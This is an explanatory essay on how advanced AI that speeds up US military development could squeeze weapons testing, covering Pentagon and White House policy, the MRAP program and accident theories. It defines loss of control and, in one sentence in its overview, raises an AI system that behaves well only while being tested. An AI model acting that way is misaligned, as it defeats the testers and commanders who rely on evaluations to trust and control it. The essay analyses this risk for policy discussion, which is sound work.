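# Accident and loss-of-control risk when advanced AI speeds up military fielding

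## What military testing is for, and how advanced AI would shorten it

Militaries test a system before troops depend on it in combat to learn whether it does what its designers intended, whether ordinary service members can operate it, and how it fails. In the United States, much of this testing comes after years of design and construction. Advanced AI could shorten those years, because design, coding and planning are largely work on documents and software. The Pentagon has begun to organize for this. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reported on guidance that took effect on September 8, 2026. Fielding means delivering a new system to operating units, and AI-compressed fielding is fielding made faster because advanced AI does or shortens the work of design, coding, planning and approval. If AI lets a military build systems much faster, what happens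 to the testing that finds their faults?

Calls for faster fielding respond to a real problem. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that 79 major Pentagon programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. Program officials often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay. The auditors are wary of that explanation because a failed test often exposes an optimistic plan that was already in trouble.

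### The path from design to combat use

Developmental testing happens while engineers are still designing the system. Contractors and government testers check components, then subsystems, then how hardware and software work together. For aircraft, the main concern at this stage is safety in flight, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the Department of the Air Force. Engineers control the conditions, so they can push a design to its limits and trace a failure to a particular part, which is hard to do in a field exercise where many things happen at once. The Pentagon's research and engineering office sets policy for these tests. But since 2020, acquisition rules have let the services choose among several procurement routes and tailor the steps in each, so program officials have some room to trim the tests themselves.

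Operational testing puts the system in front of ordinary military users, under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange, before full production or use. Testers can find problems that engineering tests miss, such as a display that confuses a tired crew or a repair that needs a tool nobody carries. A system that fails goes back to developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, a name for both the official and the independent office) oversees these tests and by statute must approve the operational test plans of every major acquisition program. A service cannot waive that approval on its own. But smaller programs come under DOT&E only when the Pentagon designates them for oversight. There is also a procurement route, called the middle tier of acquisition, that fields systems quickly by skipping some of the usual steps.

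In live-fire testing, testers shoot at a system configured for combat to learn whether its crew would survive a hit, and fire its munitions at realistic targets to learn whether they destroy what they strike. No other stage damages the equipment on purpose. The live-fire statute allows the Secretary of Defense to exempt a system from the full test by certifying to Congress that the test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical.

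In security authorization, reviewers look for ways an attacker could break into the software, and an official then decides whether it may run on military networks. A weapon can pass every firing trial and still have this kind of vulnerability. The official can accept the remaining risk and approve the system with conditions or for a limited time, and recent policy encourages that. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, signed a memo on counter-drone systems on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he wants tested systems approved within days or weeks, with interim approvals where testing indicates low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, so some details may have changed.

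The last step is approval to field the system. The approving officials produce no new test data. They examine the system's assurance, meaning the evidence and review that justify trusting it for a stated use, and they are best placed to notice that commanders plan to use it for something else. They may also consider a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a test or requirement. A waiver does not remove any latent fault (a defect that appears only under conditions the system has not yet encountered), and the units that use the system may then discover it.

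### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Weapons that pick their own targets face additional rules under Department of Defense (DoD) Directive 3000.09. The last confirmed version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ..." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

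Both kinds must go through rigorous hardware and software checks, followed by realistic developmental and operational testing, whatever procurement route the program takes. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. They must also show that it finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and stops or asks the operator when it cannot. The design must keep both the probability and the consequences of failure low. The policy does not quantify "sufficient", but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

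Autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval must come from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these weapons must still be tested. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review for urgent military need, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

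The directive's review rule and its exclusions both matter a great deal once AI speeds up development. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside what officials approved. That might happen once a decade for a missile with fixed software, but it could come up constantly for a system whose developers retrain its model every few months, and someone has to judge each time whether the change is substantial. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so AI software that ranks targets for a human planner may not be covered. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

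The Pentagon may already have revised the directive, but this is unconfirmed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted, and no news of a new text had surfaced by early December, though a revision could have received little publicity. It is also unclear whether a revision would loosen or tighten the rules, because Trump ordered agencies in the same memorandum to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

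### Accident, loss of control and misuse

Testing guards against some kinds of harm much better than others. An accident is harm that a system's operators did not intend, caused by a fault, a misunderstanding or both. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, listed a broad range of causes for such failures, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, coding errors and enemy cyber attack.

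Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. NSPM-11 calls the opposite condition "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A mild precedent for loss of control occurred in 2010, when a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link to its operators in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following its programmed return, and it flew into restricted airspace near Washington before they regained control. Nobody was hurt. The Fire Scout ran on conventional software and had no aims of its own, so the incident doesn't show loss of control at its worst. Accidents and loss of control overlap, but either can occur without the other. The Vincennes crew, for example, had full control of their missiles and could have held fire.

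Deliberate misuse is harm that the operator intends. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians with small drones in Kherson, in southern Ukraine. The drones did what their pilots wanted, so no amount of testing would have prevented the attacks. Misuse is a matter for law and command, and trading testing for speed has little effect on it.

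### Why faster building squeezes testing

Suppose an air-defense system takes seven years to build and three to test, so testing makes up 30% of the ten years troops wait for it. If AI cuts the building time to one year and testing still takes three, testing makes up 75% of a four-year wait. Dropping a year of tests would then shorten the wait by a quarter instead of a tenth. Even if AI cut the building time to nothing, testing would still take three years, so it is the obvious place left to save time for anyone under orders to go faster.

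Cutting a year of testing delivers a system one year sooner whether the whole program takes ten years or four, so a commander who refused the cut in the first case has no obvious new reason to accept it in the second. The better argument for cutting is obsolescence. If builders can produce a new version every year, a version that spends three years in testing will reach the troops after three newer versions have been built, and the enemy's equipment will have changed too.

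The example also leaves out how AI could speed up testing itself. Part of those three years is spent waiting for engineers to fix problems the tests found, and engineers who worked faster with AI would shorten that wait. Simulation can replace some trials. GAO found that most Pentagon test policies make too little use of digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system, and recommended that testers join programs earlier and test in repeated cycles. Such changes can save time without weakening the tests. Other parts of the schedule are harder to shorten, because test ranges have a limited number of open days and some kinds of wear appear only after many hours of operation.

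AI-enabled systems also tend to need more testing than the equipment they replace, for reasons listed in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the summary of the same Air Force study. These systems behave probabilistically, so one good run does not guarantee the next. New data can keep changing a system after fielding, which blurs the line between developmental and operational testing and means testing never quite ends. The study committee was certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. It also found that in 2023, before the present push for speed, the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI.

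Faster development also gives testers more versions to test. In the invented example, builders who once produced one version in seven years now produce seven. If the test staff stays the same size, each version gets a seventh of the attention. Pentagon staff may already be stretched in a similar way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 GAO review that counted more than 300 AI projects at the Pentagon. The division that helps teams learn the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February. That is over 100 projects per person, compared with about 30 at full staffing. These people educate teams and do not test systems, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how thin review has become. Still, three of the ten project officials GAO surveyed did not know whether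 anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. DOT&E has also had staff cuts since 2025.

The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes Army orders to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, breaching systems and other systems by fiscal year 2028. The incentives for individual officials are also changing. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the September counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system, and requires a signed explanation for any rejection. These rules will make it easier for an official with a long queue to approve a doubtful case.

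### Three positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some think delay is the greater danger. They argue that troops die for lack of equipment that is still in testing, that rivals will not wait, and that some lessons can only be learned in the field, so a military should tolerate more faults to get systems sooner. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy leans toward this view. Others would let AI speed up design, coding and even the running of tests, but would keep an independent office to judge the results, because builders on a deadline are poor judges of their own work. A third group fears that hurried fielding will lead to loss of control as well as ordinary accidents. Developers cannot yet fully explain or predict how their most capable models behave, so this group would keep some systems out of combat units until developers can, however urgent the need.

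Much of this disagreement is about facts. Cutting the last months of a test does little harm if testers find most of the serious faults early, but it could do great harm if the worst faults appear only late or only in combat. A longer test would be of limited help against an AI system that behaves well only while it is being tested.

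## The case that delay is the greater danger

The view that delay is the greater danger became Pentagon policy on January 9, 2026, when Pete Hegseth signed a memo to senior leaders and commanders. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, released it as its AI strategy. Hegseth described military AI as a race with no end in sight and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Hegseth did not define the word, but in that sense he was telling commanders to field systems that may not do quite what they want, because waiting for better ones would be riskier.

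### What Hegseth ordered

The memo set up seven flagship projects, each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration by users within six months. Their risks differ greatly. GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial chatbots. Agent Network develops AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, for everything from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence that runs from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure all seven by how fast they deploy and update their systems. The office also ranks a wider group of AI projects by speed and impact.

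Hegseth also ordered the AI office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. The order requires only that 30-day deployment be possible, so a commander could still choose to wait, and a vendor that shared a model before its release would give testers a head start. But Hegseth set no minimum time for testing within the 30 days, which must also cover security authorization and integration with military networks.

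Testing appears in the memo mostly as an obstacle. Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, security authorizations, test and evaluation, contracting, hiring and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding." The closing words suggest that he counts test rules among the policies that inhibit fielding, though he could have meant removing whatever slows testers down. Lopez, in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reported a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters in which Hegseth listed much the same barriers and promised to blow them up.

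A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute and passes other obstacles up for quick resolution. It therefore cannot waive the live-fire law or the legal requirement that DOT&E approve the operational test plans of major programs. Those laws protect the testing of a new missile better than the testing of an AI model, which may never count as a major program. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, and Hegseth did not say whether the board may waive parts of it. The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and also oversees the directive's minimum thresholds, so one office is now responsible for both upholding those thresholds and removing obstacles to fielding.

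### What NSPM-11 added

Five months later, President Trump himself told security agencies, in NSPM-11, to make the most advanced frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) broadly available to their staff "without delay." He did not repeat the 30-day rule, but he gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to update procurement so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors.

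The standard requires every AI system the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some its designers did not intend it for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives, and controllability is the opposite of loss of control. Steerability is close to alignment, which Hegseth had been willing to accept in imperfect form.

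Trump set no pass mark for any of the four. He gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standardized test methods for review, the same deadline he set for the plan to buy new models faster. He also asked for a road map that would include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Readers of the memorandum disagree about how much it changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz are less sure in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thinks the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, though he warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official,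 sees more continuity with the Biden administration than change, but questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the careful parts.

### The argument for speed

People who favor fast fielding argue first from what rivals are doing. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that America's competitors went on deploying military AI, with little regard for human oversight, while bureaucracy held back American agencies. If rivals will field these systems anyway, American restraint keeps only American systems off the battlefield. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis of military buying in general argues that the worst risks were overspending or moving faster than the services could absorb when the United States had an uncontested lead, but that falling behind is now a far greater risk. This part of the argument is strongest where the AI works, because a rival that rushes out an unreliable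 system may gain no lead for the United States to match.

Delay also kills people, because troops waiting for a new system go on fighting with the old one and its weaknesses. The newsletter essay *If you want it done right, you have to take your time* argues from the experience of defense programs that every delay forces the services to keep antiquated equipment in service longer while threats grow. The resulting deaths are easy to overlook because investigators look for the causes of a crash, but few ask which soldiers would have survived if a program had finished a year earlier. The essay still rejects skipping all testing because a program is already late. It recommends delivering interim versions and matching the rigor of review to the risk.

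The obsolescence problem is worse with AI because models become outdated quickly. Hegseth wrote that they become smarter and more robust every day and that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. Suppose a company releases a new model every four months and the military takes six months to review each one. By the time troops receive a model, its successor will have been out for two months, so they will always be one or two versions behind. If deployment takes one month instead, they will have the latest version for three months out of every four. If the newer model also makes fewer mistakes, the longer review keeps troops on the less safe one. But a newer model can be better on average and still fail at some military task that its predecessor handled well, and nobody will know until someone tests it.

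The last part of the argument is that early fielding is itself a way to find faults, because operators see what an enemy does while testers have to guess. On this view, a long test program only postpones the discovery. Hegseth wants to judge success by continuous experiments in the field, with operators' feedback arriving within days and updates going out faster than an enemy can adapt. How well this approach works depends on how much harm each fault does before it is found. A chatbot that garbles a supply request teaches its developers something and does almost no harm. Developers also learn when an AI targeting system picks out the wrong building, but the people inside may be killed.

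### The MRAP

The military's best-known success with hurried fielding is the mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), a truck with a high, V-shaped hull that protects its crew from bombs underneath. According to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), improvised bombs were causing about 75% of casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In February 2005, Marine commanders made an urgent request for armored vehicles, and the Marine Corps chose to send better-armored Humvees. The commanders kept asking for something stronger, but the first contract for mine-resistant, ambush-protected (MRAP) vehicles came in November 2006, 21 months after the request. An internal Marine Corps study concluded that hundreds of Marines had been killed or injured because of the delay, according to *Study* (2008), an Associated Press story published by 6abc. The study's author,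 a civilian official, blamed "gross mismanagement" and wrote that the trucks had looked like a threat to other vehicle programs.

After that the program moved quickly, according to *Rapid Acquisition of MRAP Vehicles* (Sullivan, 2009), GAO's testimony to Congress. The Navy approved production in February 2007, and the Marine Corps hired nine companies. Tests began in March. In May Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, made the MRAP the Pentagon's most important acquisition program, and the vehicle reached its initial operational capability in October. By July 2009 the companies had built 16,204 MRAPs, of which 13,848 were in the field. Congress had provided about $22.7 billion to buy them.

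The program kept its tests but bought trucks while testing was still under way. The Navy's acquisition chief had ordered it to go as fast as possible without leaving out any mandatory step, and DOT&E approved the test plan. Testers first checked whether the trucks protected their crews, and the Marine Corps placed bigger orders as results came in. Tests with stronger blasts, longer road tests of up to 12,000 miles per vehicle and the operational tests came later, when thousands of trucks were already on order. As a result, the government bought more than 100 vehicles that it never fielded as MRAPs. GAO also found that road tests revealed problems with reliability, handling and safety in every company's design.

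Nobody has settled how many lives MRAP trucks saved. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, claimed that troops in an MRAP were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in a Humvee (Breaking Defense, 2012). The military once estimated that MRAPs had saved as many as 40,000 lives. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that a year later a senior official called that figure overstated, and that new data put the number at more than 2,000 in Afghanistan. By then the Pentagon had spent $45 billion on the trucks, which is at most about $22 million per life saved, and less if lives saved in Iraq are included.

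Two economists doubt even the lower figure. In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) defended their earlier study, which compared monthly deaths in Army units with each unit's mix of light, medium and heavy vehicles, adjusting for troop numbers, place and month. Replacing light vehicles with medium ones saved lives in infantry units, at a cost they mostly judged worthwhile. Replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones did not noticeably reduce deaths.

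The economists accept that heavy vehicles better protect their crews when a bomb goes off. But insurgents may attack soldiers on foot instead, and soldiers who feel safe may take more risks. Armored and cavalry units that received the heavy vehicles used them more and used tanks and other better-armed vehicles less. Carter's figure doesn't account for these effects. The Army records that the economists used missed some early heavy vehicles, though the economists argue that there were too few to matter. The Pentagon answered the critics by citing classified data that they had not seen. Gates replied that thousands of troops were alive because of the trucks, though nobody could work out the exact number.

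The accident record is clearer. *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* (Miles, 2008) reported 78 accidents by July 2008, when almost 10,000 trucks were in Iraq and Afghanistan. Five accidents were fatal, and 43 involved rollovers. Soft road shoulders gave way under the trucks' weight, and low power lines caught on the roofs and shocked crew members. Engineers had known from the start that such a tall vehicle could tip over, and officials accepted the risk because bombs were killing more people. They trained the drivers and handed out cards with rollover procedures. Monthly rollovers fell from ten in April to three in June, even as about 215 more trucks arrived each week. Five fatal accidents are a small loss if the trucks saved 2,000 lives, but they are harder to justify if the economists are right that the heavy trucks made little difference to total deaths.

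By the Pentagon's figures, fielding the MRAP quickly was worthwhile. The first trucks arrived in March 2007 to have their radios and other equipment installed, and operational tests ended in June 2008, so finishing the tests first would have delayed those trucks by more than a year. But the program had already lost 21 months to indecision before the first contract, and it saved time by reordering tests, not by skipping them. The MRAP is therefore good evidence for deciding quickly and running tests alongside production, but much weaker evidence for dropping tests.

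The MRAP was also easy to field quickly. Sullivan told Congress that the biggest difference from ordinary programs was that existing technology could meet its requirements. He added that other programs could not all have top priority and nearly unlimited money. Testers could set off a bomb under the truck and see what happened to the crew compartment, and its worst road hazard, rollover, was obvious from its shape. A frontier model a few weeks old is not proven technology in this sense, and an operator cannot tell where it will fail by looking at it.

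### A comparison without an estimate

The main objection to Hegseth's memo is that he asserts which risk is greater without estimating either one. He gives no casualty figures or failure rates. He also doesn't say which systems he means, so the same judgment covers an office chatbot and an agent that helps choose targets. It may well be right for the chatbot. For the targeting agent, the answer depends on how many people die because of each month of delay and how much a shorter test raises the chance of a deadly failure. With those two numbers, one could calculate a break-even point.

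The measures of progress Hegseth asked for do not include a count of errors, accidents or near misses, so a project that deploys quickly and fails often could appear successful in its monthly reports for quite a while. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the department judges success by how fast it adopts technology and ignores reliability and performance. That is a little unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact" and said that future funding would depend mainly on these and on usage.

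The Department of War does not appear to have answered this objection directly. *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, its press release for the strategy, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era." Hegseth told his audience at SpaceX that barriers to fielding now count as operational risks. Both men repeated the claim without offering a number.

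Supporters of the memo could fairly reply that people who want longer tests rarely offer numbers either, and that waiting also risks soldiers' lives. Such numbers are hard to produce. Even after years of war and thousands of attacks, official estimates of the lives saved by the MRAP, an armored truck, differed by a factor of twenty. But a rough estimate can be good enough to act on. In 2007 officials knew that bombs caused most casualties, and they had a fair idea of how the truck would fail. In his memo, Hegseth asks commanders to accept the same kind of tradeoff between speed and testing for AI systems without either piece of information.

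## The case for developing faster while keeping an independent test

Some critics of Hegseth's memo agree that the Pentagon builds things too slowly, but they want to keep an independent test. They argue, in part, that the old, slow way of building software causes accidents, so a faster way could be safer.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Machine Failing* (2024). American military programs usually develop software through a "waterfall" process, in which they write requirements, then design, code, test and deliver the software, finishing each stage before starting the next. Operators give feedback during testing, near the end. Ding thinks involving them this late makes accidents more likely in three ways.

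One risk of involving operators late in development is a confusing interface, which designers are more likely to produce if they never watch a crew use it under stress. Drones have crashed, for example, because the buttons for different settings looked alike. Operators also use equipment in ways that designers do not expect, and involving them late leaves fewer chances to discover the resulting vulnerabilities. By the time operators point out a hazard, the program has often spent so much on the design that a fix is too expensive, so the software enters service with a known fault.

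Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70–90% of the decisions that affect safety were made in the concept stage. The study appears to date from 1984, so it is weak evidence about modern software.

### What three theories of accidents imply for speed

Two older theories give other causes for accidents. Normal-accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, holds that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In such systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In 1979, for example, American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack because someone had loaded training data just as a circuit briefly failed.

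Supporters of high-reliability theory are more hopeful. They studied American aircraft carriers and submarines with excellent safety records and concluded that an organization can prevent such accidents if it learns from its failures and lets experienced people on the scene depart from procedure.

Each of the three theories has implications for fielding sped up by AI, though none is about it. If Perrow is right, testing will miss many of the worst failures however long it lasts, because those failures come from rare coincidences. Faster fielding would be dangerous mainly because it connects more complex systems to one another, and the remedy would be simpler systems that leave people more time to intervene. If the high-reliability theorists are right, the danger is inexperience. A crew that gets new software every few months may never learn its quirks, so a military could safely field new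 software only as fast as it could retrain people.

Ding's theory offers the most support for faster development, provided that operators take part from the start. But he objects to the order of the work rather than its length. If AI shortened every stage of a waterfall program from years to months, operators would still be brought in last, and his theory gives no reason to expect fewer accidents. He also accepts that a sequential process may suit hardware, which fails in more predictable ways than software, and an autonomous combat vehicle combines the two.

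### The Vincennes and the McCain

Ding tests his theory on four cases, including a series of Patriot missile accidents in 2003, discussed at more length later. The oldest case is the Vincennes. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded the Iranian airliner as climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. The display didn't show whether an aircraft was going up or down, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on scratch paper during combat.

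Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems of this kind during the Vietnam War. He pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s and told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. His managers had some fair objections. The screen was short of space, the crew might already have too much information, and the width of the radar beam could distort the calculation. They also pointed out that the Navy had never asked for it. According to Jaffe, the Navy's review of the software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours, and the officers RCA heard from had never operated such systems.

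Other explanations also fit. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and attached the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received data on a plane that really was descending. This is close to what Perrow's theory predicts, though Ding replies that the software should have alerted operators to the change. High-reliability theorists can point to the ship's tactical officer. A fellow officer told Newsweek that the tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen for sticky notes.

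Ding's best evidence on the Vincennes comes from a GAO report published three weeks after the shootdown. The auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight could hardly have shaped what people told them. They found that the Navy had tested Aegis at a land site that could not fire missiles, using a version that differed from the fleet's. In other tests, crews could predict roughly when an attack would come, its direction and the kind of threat. This is evidence of weak testing more than of late feedback, so it supports the case for realistic operational testing at least as well as it supports Ding's theory.

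In the second accident, on August 21, 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed crew members at different stations to take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The system's developers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting the Navy's experts on how people use equipment. Crews regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

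Civilian investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board gave more weight to the Navy's management. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's failure to oversee the ship effectively, which led to poor training and procedures. NTSB's full report lists the navigation system's design as one of eight safety issues, alongside the crew's fatigue and training. The investigators did agree with Ding that the touch screens made errors more likely. Ding argues that military boards of inquiry avoid blaming procurement officials, but that cannot explain a civilian agency's conclusions. The McCain collision fits high-reliability theory about as well as it fits Ding's theory.

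### The Kabul airlift

Ding's only example of fast development going well comes from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the United States flew out more than 120,000 people. Planners scheduled flights with SlapShot, an application from the Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run. The unit releases small updates often and revises them as users respond. Kessel Run grew out of problems at an operations center in Qatar, where planners in 2016 arranged refueling flights with magnetic pucks on a whiteboard, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

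SlapShot slowed as the airlift grew. On August 23 it had to handle anything from 20 to 200 missions, and its screens took three to six minutes to load, according to *Kessel Run's SlapShot saves lives* (2021), an article from DVIDS, the military's media service. Engineers cut the load time to about three seconds. Ding reports that the team made its fixes within 12 hours, with liaison officers passing on what users needed. The program that Kessel Run replaced, which Lockheed Martin won in 2006, still had little contact with its users a decade later.

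This is good evidence that a team in close contact with users can repair software quickly. It is much weaker evidence about accidents, because the fault was slowness, which every user noticed at once. A targeting program can rank the wrong building first without running any slower. The worst outcome Ding describes for the airlift was a plane taking off without refueling support and having to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. He also cautions that the benefits were limited to one mission, and that rapid updates may not suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

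Some of the praise Ding quotes is about different software. A general called Kessel Run's product reliable and adaptable, but Ding's source, Blumenstein's *Kessel Run's C2IMERA used during Afghan evacuation*, is about another application, which the unit develops with the contractor Leidos.

Kessel Run is also an awkward model for people who want to keep an independent test. Katz and Ising (2021), writing for the unit, describe a request for a new suite of planning applications. Users wanted to "field & test it" even though they expected some difficulty at first, and Kessel Run delivered it three weeks later. The users planned to find faults by using the software, which is close to what Hegseth wants. That is reasonable for a scheduling tool when a person checks the schedule.

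### How much the four cases prove

Three of Ding's cases are accidents that followed waterfall development, but he also describes waterfall as the typical way the military builds software. If 95% of military software came from waterfall programs and the method made no difference to safety, three accidents picked at random would all involve waterfall software about 86% of the time. To show that the method matters, Ding would need to compare accident rates for weapons built by waterfall and weapons built by fast iteration, and he has no cases of the second kind.

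He partly answers this by choosing accidents that other scholars treat as standard examples of the rival theories, which makes the test harder for his own. He also looks in each case for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known design fault that simpler systems or better training would not have removed. The missing altitude indicator is close to such a fault, although Jaffe was recalling 1970s arguments in a 2023 interview. The cases make it plausible that hearing from operators late contributes to accidents, but they cannot show how often it does.

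Fast iteration also depends on frequent use. SlapShot's developers heard from people who were using it around the clock, but an air-defense crew may go years without a real engagement. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) similarly contrasts the many training opportunities AI needs with the rarity and unpredictability of war. Weapon developers would mostly learn from exercises, so they need someone to make those exercises resemble combat, which is already the job of operational testers.

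### Testing throughout development

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), two former directors of DOT&E, want to rebuild operational testing around the methods of modern software companies, which test each change as they make it. AI could write test cases, trace requirements and coordinate trials across many laboratories at once. Units would try small updates alongside proven equipment, and commanders could reverse them. But Schmidt and Guertin would not let an algorithm certify a weapon without human judgment, and they want testers to validate the automated tools first. They write that few projects have yet shown that computer models can support true operational testing in changing battlefield conditions. Cutting human testers before the tools work could therefore leave the military without either the testers or working tools to replace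 them.

They also argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on equipment whose limits they do not know. This is plausible, but they give no example. They acknowledge that people may also trust AI too much. If so, an untested system could spread quickly through the force, and commanders would not have slow adoption as a sign of a problem.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* gives a better example of distrust. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built an AI pilot that beat a human in simulated dogfights. When it flew a real aircraft, the test pilots on board kept switching it off because of the unusual maneuvers that had excited its developers in simulation. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws the same lesson as Ding, that operators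 should be involved long before operational testing. The episode also shows the limits of simulation, which most plans for faster testing rely on heavily.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI center, goes further. He expects wartime updates within hours or days and suggests training people in combat units to test them, because a central test facility could not keep up. These testers would understand local conditions better than anyone in Washington. But they would probably serve under the commander who wants the update, so they would lose much of the independence that Schmidt and Guertin want to protect.

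GAO's December 2025 report proposes the most detailed policy changes. Nine of its 13 recommendations detail how to involve testers earlier and repeat test cycles. Testers would help write each program's acquisition strategy, its overall plan for developing and buying a system. They would use digital twins and digital threads, the linked data that follow a system from design into service. The other four would add agreements with end users to test plans on how operators will give feedback throughout. GAO addressed the recommendations to the Pentagon as a whole and to the Air Force, Army and Navy.

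Involving testers earlier could save some programs many months. Air Force testers told GAO that they sometimes needed an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor, because the contract hadn't covered these. Officials in nearly half the programs GAO examined said they had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy.

The Pentagon agreed to seven recommendations, partly agreed to five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, though the Air Force considered parts of its existing policy sufficient. The department's central test offices partly accepted their three. They said they had no authority to require testers' involvement in acquisition strategies until the acquisition office changed its policy, which that office agreed to do. The Navy partly accepted two but planned to wait for the department's new policy, and it refused to require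 user agreements. It argued that its programs already consult fleet operators about test conditions, but GAO replied that this does not commit them to hearing from operators throughout.

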